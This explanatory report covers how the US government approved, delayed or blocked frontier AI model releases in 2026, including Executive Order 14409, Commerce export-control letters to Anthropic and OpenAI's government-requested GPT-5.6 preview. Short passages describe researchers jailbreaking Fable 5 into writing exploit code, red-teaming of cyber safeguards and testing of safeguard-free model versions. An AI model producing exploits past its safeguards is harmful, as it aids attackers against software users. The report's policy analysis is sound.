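# Government-approved releases of AI models as a precedent for security regulation by capability

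## What is a government-approved release of an AI model?

A government-approved release of an AI model is one whose timing or recipients a government has cleared, whether by legal order or by request. Until 2026 American developers mostly decided for themselves when to release a new model and who could use it. In April of that year Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary federal review of models with advanced hacking ability. Later that month the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to another Anthropic model.

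These measures concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of Mythos, attributed the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. The useful product and the dangerous one are therefore the same model, so a government can't restrict only the dangerous one.

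### Weights, hosted access and staged releases

A trained model consists of a large set of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has the weights can run a copy. Most leading American developers keep their weights private and offer hosted access, which means the model runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers, and customers send it text and get replies. The developer can refuse a customer, watch for misuse, add filters or switch the model off for everyone. Releasing an open-weight model, which anyone can download, means giving up these controls. Officials can ask a company to delay or narrow a hosted release, and can ask again later, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the weights once other people have copies.

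Safeguards on a hosted model include training it to refuse some requests and running separate filters on its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safeguards should have blocked.

In a staged release, the developer gives a model first to chosen organisations, often called trusted partners, and to everyone else later or never. The aim is usually to let the partners fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic released Mythos this way. It named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could all use the model through Anthropic's own service or one of three cloud platforms, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In October 2026,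 Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three tiers of access that security teams apply for.

Staging a release does not by itself make it government-approved. Anthropic was talking to US officials about Mythos in April, but it presented both the decision to withhold the model and the list of partners as its own.

### Four levels of government involvement

Governments can involve themselves in a release to four different degrees. The main difference between them is what happens to a company that refuses.

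The lightest form of government involvement is testing by agreement. A company lets government evaluators use a model, usually before its public release, and they report their findings to the company. The company can release the model whatever the results. Because no official has cleared the release, testing alone does not make it government-approved.

A request to delay or limit a release comes next. In an early case from the spring of 2026, administration officials asked Anthropic to hold off on a step it had planned, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Sarkariforms. No law obliges a company to comply, but refusing can still hurt the company, since the government is also a large customer and can turn to harsher measures. Anthropic had already experienced this in a contract dispute that began in February, when it insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to govern autonomous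 weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. Company sources told Axios that the developers were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). How voluntary a request is depends as much on the possible consequences of refusing as on its wording.

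An agency can use an existing power to impose a binding requirement that a single developer get a licence for a specific transaction. The June action took this form. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) describes a private letter from the Commerce Department that restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5, after which the model went offline within days of its launch.

At the fourth level, approval required by statute, the legislature forbids the release of certain kinds of models until an agency approves them. The United States has no such law, and Trump's order does not try to create an equivalent. Section 3(c) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), bars reading the release provisions as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Some bills in Congress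 would make testing compulsory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites one, H.R. 6356, that would mandate evaluation of certain models before deployment. Such testing amounts to an approval requirement only if the law also lets someone refuse the release.

Executive Order 14409 falls between the first two levels. It offers developers a way to have their models tested, which the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) called an "early look" for the government, but it also lets officials help choose the trusted partners.

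### What each agency can and cannot do

Four federal bodies come up repeatedly in the events of 2026, and only one of them can stop a company from doing something.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It can examine unreleased models that developers provide and recommend changes, but it cannot demand a model or block a release. It also has no permanent legal standing because Congress has not passed any of the draft bills that would grant it, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May.

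The centre is also small and unsettled. AP, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, put its budget in November 2026 at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. One director lost the job within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its evaluations. Two former officials told AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politics influence the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and by November the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards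 for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The testing agreements of May use the older name.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence service, breaks into foreign networks and helps defend American ones, so it has more relevant expertise than any civilian agency. Breaking Defense (2026) described its role in the June order as central. The Director of the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models, meaning those above a classified threshold of cyber capability. The order gives the NSA no power to make a developer submit a model or to hold one back. The order does not mention CAISI, which had done most of the government's testing until then, and it includes NIST's director only among the officials whom the agencies in charge must consult.

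The legal authority belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. BIS can require a licence for an export by writing to a single company, without first making a public rule. Anthropic received one of these letters, known as "is informed" letters, in June. The power covers only exports, which in law include some transfers of technology to foreigners inside the United States. BIS has no general authority over what an American company offers to American customers. That limit made little practical difference in June, because Fable 5 went offline for everyone.

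The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. Its head, Sean Cairncross, must be consulted on the NSA's threshold. In the spring, the office was also drafting a separate framework under which the Pentagon would safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The order gives the office no power over developers, so its influence depends on its standing inside the administration, which was in dispute. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Cairncross was holding technical meetings in Washington while clashing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

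### Testing by agreement, 2024 to 2026

CAISI began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after its 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, and the institute would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) noted that the agreements were not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service later identified two further gaps: the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and several frontier developers had not signed one.

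The arrangement continued after the change of president. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025 and presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". Tom's Hardware reported that its work stayed much the same and still involved evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their existing agreements, so by Tom's Hardware's count all five major American frontier developers were now taking part. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. It added that developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can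 measure all of the underlying model's capabilities, including those the safeguards would block. Specialists from other agencies can join in through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

Any stricter system would probably draw on the experience gained from these forty evaluations, but the count doesn't measure how deep each one went. Jessica Ji, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gold in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that NIST's centre lacks the staff and computing power that large technology companies have for rigorous testing. NIST also did not report any case in which a result had changed a release date.

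### Why Mythos changed the White House's policy

The second Trump administration began by removing federal oversight of AI. On 20 January 2025, Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, which had called for developers to carry out safety evaluations and report on models with possible military uses. Three days later, he signed an order directing officials to end Biden's other measures on advanced AI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 presented development as a race with China that the United States would win by removing regulation.

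On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos. Over a few weeks, the company had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. Anthropic reported that the model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering.

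About a week before the release, Vice President JD Vance and Bessent questioned the heads of the leading AI companies about the security of their models, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relayed a CNBC report. Vance had championed deregulation, and TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* attributes his change of tone to a White House briefing on Mythos. On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's leaders to the Treasury to warn them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Ten days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were meeting Anthropic's chief executive, and that the Treasury and other agencies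 hoped to obtain the model.

By early May the White House was considering a formal review. Officials had two motives, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Considers Vetting AI Models Before They Are Released*. They wanted to avoid the political fallout of a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack, and to learn whether new models had abilities that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could use. Some favoured a system in which the government would see models first but could not block them. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes one option that would have put the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the director of national intelligence in charge. The second motive complicates the choice of the NSA, which may want to use the same models whose dangers it judges.

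Anthropic could withhold its own model, but not those of other developers, who were close behind. By 5 May, Axios reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's capabilities and Chinese developers were racing to catch up. Because other companies might choose differently from Anthropic, a policy for the next several models needed somebody outside the companies.

Klare gives two other causes, the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic and evidence of advanced models getting around their guardrails. Both probably affected the mood in Washington, but the quarrel better explains a second directive, an early June memorandum that lets the government drop AI suppliers whose conduct conflicts with its policy. The executive order's review covers only cyber capability, which suggests that Mythos prompted it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials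 finished the details of that review in early August. The White House had still not published them when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September.

### Security regulation by capability

The June order is an example of security regulation by capability, which sets rules for one kind of danger, such as hacking or biological weapons, instead of for AI in general. The rules apply to a model because of something it can do. This approach is also called sector-specific security regulation, which is a little confusing because "sector" usually means an industry.

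Industry regulation covers the companies in a particular industry. Banking supervisors, for example, oversee banks, whatever software the banks use. When Bessent and Powell met in April with the bank chiefs, they could press the chiefs to strengthen their banks' defences, but banking supervision gave them no say over which customers Anthropic served. A capability rule instead applies to the developer, whether the eventual target of an attack is a bank, a hospital or a power grid.

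General AI law is broader than a capability rule because it covers all AI systems and can address discrimination, privacy or misleading advice as well as security. A model that is poor at hacking would fall below a cyber threshold but could still violate a general law. Amos Toh, of the Brennan Center for Justice, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter, with the executive discretion and secrecy that come with it, overshadows the risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. That fairly describes what a capability rule leaves out. Its supporters can answer that the omission is deliberate, and that an administration hostile to AI regulation would not have accepted anything broader.

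The approach also needs a separate test for every danger. For chemistry, CAISI has worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. But what matters for security is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools, and exam scores are only indirect evidence of that.

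## What did the US government approve, delay or block in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government restricted three new models. It used export controls against two from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected customers for 13 days at the government's request. In September, officials reportedly asked both companies to withhold new models from British government testers until American testers had finished. For most other models, it isn't clear whether officials changed anything.

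The evidence is uneven. Reporters saw copies of the two letters in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set the terms for Anthropic, and OpenAI publicly confirmed that the government had asked it to limit GPT-5.6. But most of what is known about the conversations behind these decisions comes from anonymous sources.

The table counts a restriction from the day users lost a model, or the day a limited preview opened, to the day access widened.

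| Model | Level of involvement | Who decided | Days of restriction | Conditions | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Binding licence requirement | Commerce Secretary | 19 (12 June to 1 July) | Licence for any foreign user; Anthropic later added a filter and made four commitments | Anthropic's account; press reports of the letters |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Binding licence requirement, then an approved list | Commerce Secretary | 14 (12 to 26 June), then approved US organisations only | Lutnick could change the list at any time | Terms of the letter and rough size of the list, through the press |
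| GPT-5.6 | Request | Two White House offices and Commerce, according to unnamed sources; OpenAI alone, according to the White House | 13 (26 June to 9 July) | About 20 customers at first; government testing | OpenAI's account, without customer names |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Early government access | Google | None known | None known from the government | Google's statement that the government had the model early |
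| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Coordination on wider access | Anthropic, as far as is known | Open-ended from 1 September | US organisations only | Anthropic's announcement and test results |
| GPT-6 Astra | US role unknown | OpenAI, as far as is known | None known | None known | British testing before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Request about foreign testers | Office of the National Cyber Director, according to unnamed sources | None known for the public | US testing before British testing | An unnamed official's defence of the policy |

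### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners doing defensive security work. In its launch post, Anthropic described the Mythos 5 deployment as a collaboration with the US government.

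Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that the authorities raised no objection when Anthropic announced its release plan. If that is right, taking part in voluntary testing gave Anthropic no assurance about what the government would do after the release.

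Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the letter required a licence before any export or transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. This covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The Commerce Department had never before used its export-control powers in this way.

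The order took effect immediately, and the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for Americans too. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick feared use of the models by military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern. These accounts can both be true, since Lutnick could name the users he was worried about without giving the evidence.

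The evidence was apparently a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic considered the finding minor, and many outside security experts agreed. The administration says Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to take it seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

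The Commerce Department seems to have made the decision on its own. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). Officials have stated few other facts on the record about the government's internal process.

Anthropic complied, but argued that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It wrote that applying this standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases. It repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law by Congress and grounded in technical facts.

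### The letter of 26 June

Two weeks of talks followed. Fortune (2026) reported, citing people familiar with them, that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role to reduce friction. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which partly reversed the first. He wrote that work with Anthropic had brought significant progress and that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach users who shouldn't have them. He concluded that the safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Gold, *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*).

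Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter and their foreign employees. The controls still applied to everyone else. Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to change the list "at any time". He also noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models, but gave no details.

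The annex covered around 100 organisations, including government agencies and private companies, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited by Berker (2026). Anthropic described them only as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The terms of the letter do not come from unnamed sources.

Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. This was probably because Mythos 5 had a short list of known users whom officials could check one by one. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safety depended on the safeguards that the Amazon researchers had got around.

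### The end of the controls

At the time of the second letter, Fortune noted, it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. Four days later, Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter to catch the technique in Amazon's report. The filter blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic would send the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. However, the filter also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

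Researchers from CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, government testers thought well of the safeguards Fable 5 had when another part of the same department blocked it.

Anthropic also made four commitments:

- For models that push forward the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it would give designated government partners expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help.
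- It would quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It would set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for it.
- It would work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

It is unclear whether the government demanded any of this. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic presented them as a mix of existing work and new proposals. In his public explanation, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to his department's evaluation of the diversion risks that the models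 "now presented".

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own services and was to return to outside cloud platforms later.

On 1 July, AP's *Trump Administration Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Models* (2026) reported that only US organisations approved by the government were regaining access to Mythos 5. Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about the model's other earlier partners, in the US and abroad, although it no longer needed a licence to serve them. The approved list thus seems to have stayed in use informally after the legal order behind it ended.

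### GPT-5.6 and the 13-day preview

On Wednesday 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company to give GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. Officials would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Stan called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch, although officials had already asked Anthropic in the spring to hold off on a planned step.

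The request came out of talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to The Information, as relayed by The Decoder, Lutnick phoned Altman after OpenAI had shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials, and warned the company not to go ahead without the agreement of more agencies. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) confirms that the two men discussed the release that Wednesday, but the warning rests on The Information's account. Lutnick had no order in force against OpenAI, but he had used one against its main rival twelve days earlier, which Altman almost certainly remembered.

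OpenAI opened the preview on Friday 26 June, hours before Anthropic announced the partial return of Mythos 5. It included Sol, the most capable model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) stated that the government had asked for the limited preview and that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. It did not say whether officials could reject a customer, but Altman's message to staff suggests that they could. So does his post on X objecting to "the government picking the customers", quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. O'Brien put the number of approved customers at roughly 20, and OpenAI did not name them.

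OpenAI complied with the request but wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, security teams and foreign partners who needed them. It accepted the preview as the best route to a wide release within weeks. Berker reported that Altman called the staggered launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned a broader one.

OpenAI also had its own reasons to be careful. In its tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself, so it stayed below OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. But OpenAI wrote that benchmarks can't capture every way of using a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. OpenAI might have staged the launch to some extent anyway, so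 not all 13 days should be attributed to the government.

On Tuesday 7 July, one unnamed source told Axios that the administration had approved OpenAI's public release of GPT-5.6. CAISI had done further testing, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. That night the company announced a public launch for Thursday 9 July. Meanwhile, it began widening the preview globally, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

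A White House official disputed this account, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the company. This is correct as a description of the law, because the June order bars mandatory preclearance. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement that it had limited the release because the government asked, since a company can choose to follow a request that isn't legally binding.

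GPT-5.6 was a milder case for users than Fable 5, because OpenAI's customers had to wait for a new model while Anthropic's lost one they had already started using. Axios reported that both companies were pressing the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a written process. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman and co-author of a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were deciding who got the newest models, company by company and without any law or oversight.

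### Google's cyber model

Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber on 21 July, a small, cheap model that it had trained further to find, confirm and patch security flaws. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google said it had made the model available to the government before release.

Google offered Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber only to governments and trusted partners, in a pilot programme that it planned to expand. Popa and Flynn (2026) write in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* that Google itself chose to limit access because attackers could use the same skills. Google had some grounds for caution, since in two hours of work on the company's own systems, the model found flaws that would let an outsider run code on them, and then wrote a fully reliable exploit that got past standard defences.

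Popa and Flynn do not mention a US review, and no report suggests that officials chose the partners or the date. The available evidence suggests that Google gave the government early access and then carried out an ordinary staged release. Google could also restrict a specialised product while still selling its general Gemini models, which was harder for Anthropic to do with Fable 5.

### The September releases

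It became harder to tell what the government had reviewed after officials finished the details of the voluntary review in August and kept them secret. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 27 August that the NSA's deputy director would not name the companies taking part. Most of the evidence after that comes from what the companies chose to disclose.

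On 1 September, Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale and released Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government to expand access at home and abroad, according to tbreak's (2026) summary of the announcement. The company had described Mythos 5 in almost the same terms two months earlier. The arrangement began with a legal order in June and had apparently carried over to the new model without another order.

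Anthropic published much more about private testing of these models than about any government testing. Its *System Card* (2026), the technical report that came with the release, names three outside firms that tried to break Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. One, Trajectory Labs, got no complete working exploit out of Fable 5.1 alone in about 74 hours of trying. The report's account of this outside testing names no government body, although ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* states that US testing organisations got access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

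OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at around the same time. Britain's AI Security Institute is known to have tested the model before its public release, but there is no public information about what the US government did, if anything.

### The request about Britain's AI Security Institute

Mythos 5.1 was the first model that Anthropic did not give before release to the AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. British officials saw this as part of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by ITPro.

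Three more models followed on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. Its unnamed sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Neither company had answered ITPro's request for confirmation when ITPro published its article.

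A senior US official, also unnamed, defended the practice to Politico, saying "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The remark makes the report more credible, since the official justified the request instead of denying it. But the claim that the policy applied to every new model is hard to check. The British institute took part in testing Fable 5 before the June launch and also tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Both cases fit the policy only if American testers went first, and nobody has published the order of the tests.

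Taken literally, the request concerned only who tests first, but if American testing runs up to the launch date, the British institute gets no pre-release test. Once a model is public, the institute can use it like any other customer, but only with the safeguards switched on. The request is also hard to reconcile with the White House's statement in July that the scope of a release was up to the companies.

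If Britain doesn't test a model, everyone could know less about its dangers. When Anthropic left the British institute out of the Mythos 5.1 tests, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that the institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models has no power, and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

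### The newest models

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again as one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams and life scientists to apply for the less restricted version through the company's own verification programmes, and doesn't mention government approval or a limit to US organisations. Officials may no longer help choose the users, or they may still do so without Anthropic publicising it.

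It is also unknown whether the government reviewed Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before their release. The review's rules are secret and its participants are unnamed, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that no review took place.

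## How does the review under Executive Order 14409 work, and is it voluntary?

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether an unreleased model counts as a covered frontier model, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and agree with them on which organisations get it first. The order does not require any of this and sets no penalty for refusing. Whether a large company can refuse in practice is less clear, because the Commerce Department used a different legal power to restrict two models ten days after the signing, and the detailed rules of the review are still secret.

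### What section 3 sets up

Section 3 gave three agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build the review: the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks. They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department. The final text required Commerce to act through the director of NIST, which the May draft did not, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). This gave Commerce's part of the review to NIST rather than BIS.

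Under section 3(a), the agencies' first task was to develop a classified benchmarking process to test models' hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to learn its model's score or the threshold.

The director of the NSA then makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order's phrase "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or applying it to a particular model, and the director probably does both. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The order sets no deadline for the director's decision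 and provides no appeal.

Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework, designed together with AI developers, through which they "would be able to" do three things:

- They can ask the government to determine whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
- If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days. Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property apply, because officials would be handling a valuable unreleased product.
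- They can work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

Section 2 of the order suggests what the partners are for. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July as GOLD EAGLE. If all works as intended, it will distribute patches for the flaws that partners find with a new model.

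The order leaves out much of what a regulator would normally have. It sets no safety standard for a model to pass, and it does not specify what happens if testers find something alarming on day 29 or who decides if the company and the government disagree about a partner.

### When the 30 days end

The White House's text of the order says the 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. Many reports instead count the 30 days back from the public release. Breaking Defense described agencies and selected companies getting access "for 30 days prior to publication", and CBS News also placed the period before release in general. If the developer releases the model to partners before the public, the public waits longer than these reports suggest.

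Suppose a developer gives officials a covered model on 1 March, the officials use the full 30 days, and the partner phase then lasts 13 days, as it did for GPT-5.6. The table compares this timeline with the 90 days in the draft order that Trump nearly signed in May.

| Step | Signed order (30 days) | May draft (90 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Government gets access | 1 March | 1 March |
| Trusted partners get access | 31 March | 30 May |
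| Public release | 13 April | 12 June |
| Total wait | 43 days | 103 days |

The last column assumes that the draft's 90 days ended at the same point as the signed order's 30. This seems likely because Just Security, a legal and policy journal, places the change from 90 days to 30 in the same clause, section 3(b)(ii). If the draft instead counted the 90 days to the public release, the public would have got the model on 30 May.

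The 43 days are not a legal limit. Officials may finish early, but the NSA's decision on whether the model is covered may add time at the start. The partner phase has no maximum length, and for Mythos 5.1 it was open-ended.

A 90-day review would have been long by the industry's standards. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and its successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, 84 days later. Trump called off the May signing hours before the ceremony because of concerns that the order could slow American companies in their race with China. In the weeks before, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had floated licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. But the May draft, like the signed order, only offered developers a voluntary review.

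### Why clause 3(c) did not prevent the June order

The other important change from the draft was the addition of clause 3(c), which disclaims mandatory licensing. Less than two weeks after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That requirement does not legally contradict the clause, although it appears to.

Clause 3(c) governs how officials and courts read section 3, so an agency can't cite that section as its authority for a licence requirement. But the clause doesn't forbid an agency to impose one under another law. Clause 5(a) makes this explicit, providing that nothing in the order impairs "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". Presidents routinely include this sentence in executive orders. Here it meant that BIS kept every export-control power it had held on 1 June. Commerce Secretary Lutnick relied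 on those powers and did not need section 3. Neither clause settles whether export law extends to a hosted AI model.

Anthropic also couldn't have sued solely on the grounds that the government had broken the spirit of 3(c). Under clause 5(c), another standard provision, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States.

So 3(c) gave developers less protection than it seemed to. The president may also have given up very little by including it. According to a second article in Just Security, Trump never had the legal power to create a permit system by executive order alone. He would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress, and courts would quickly have stopped an attempt without either.

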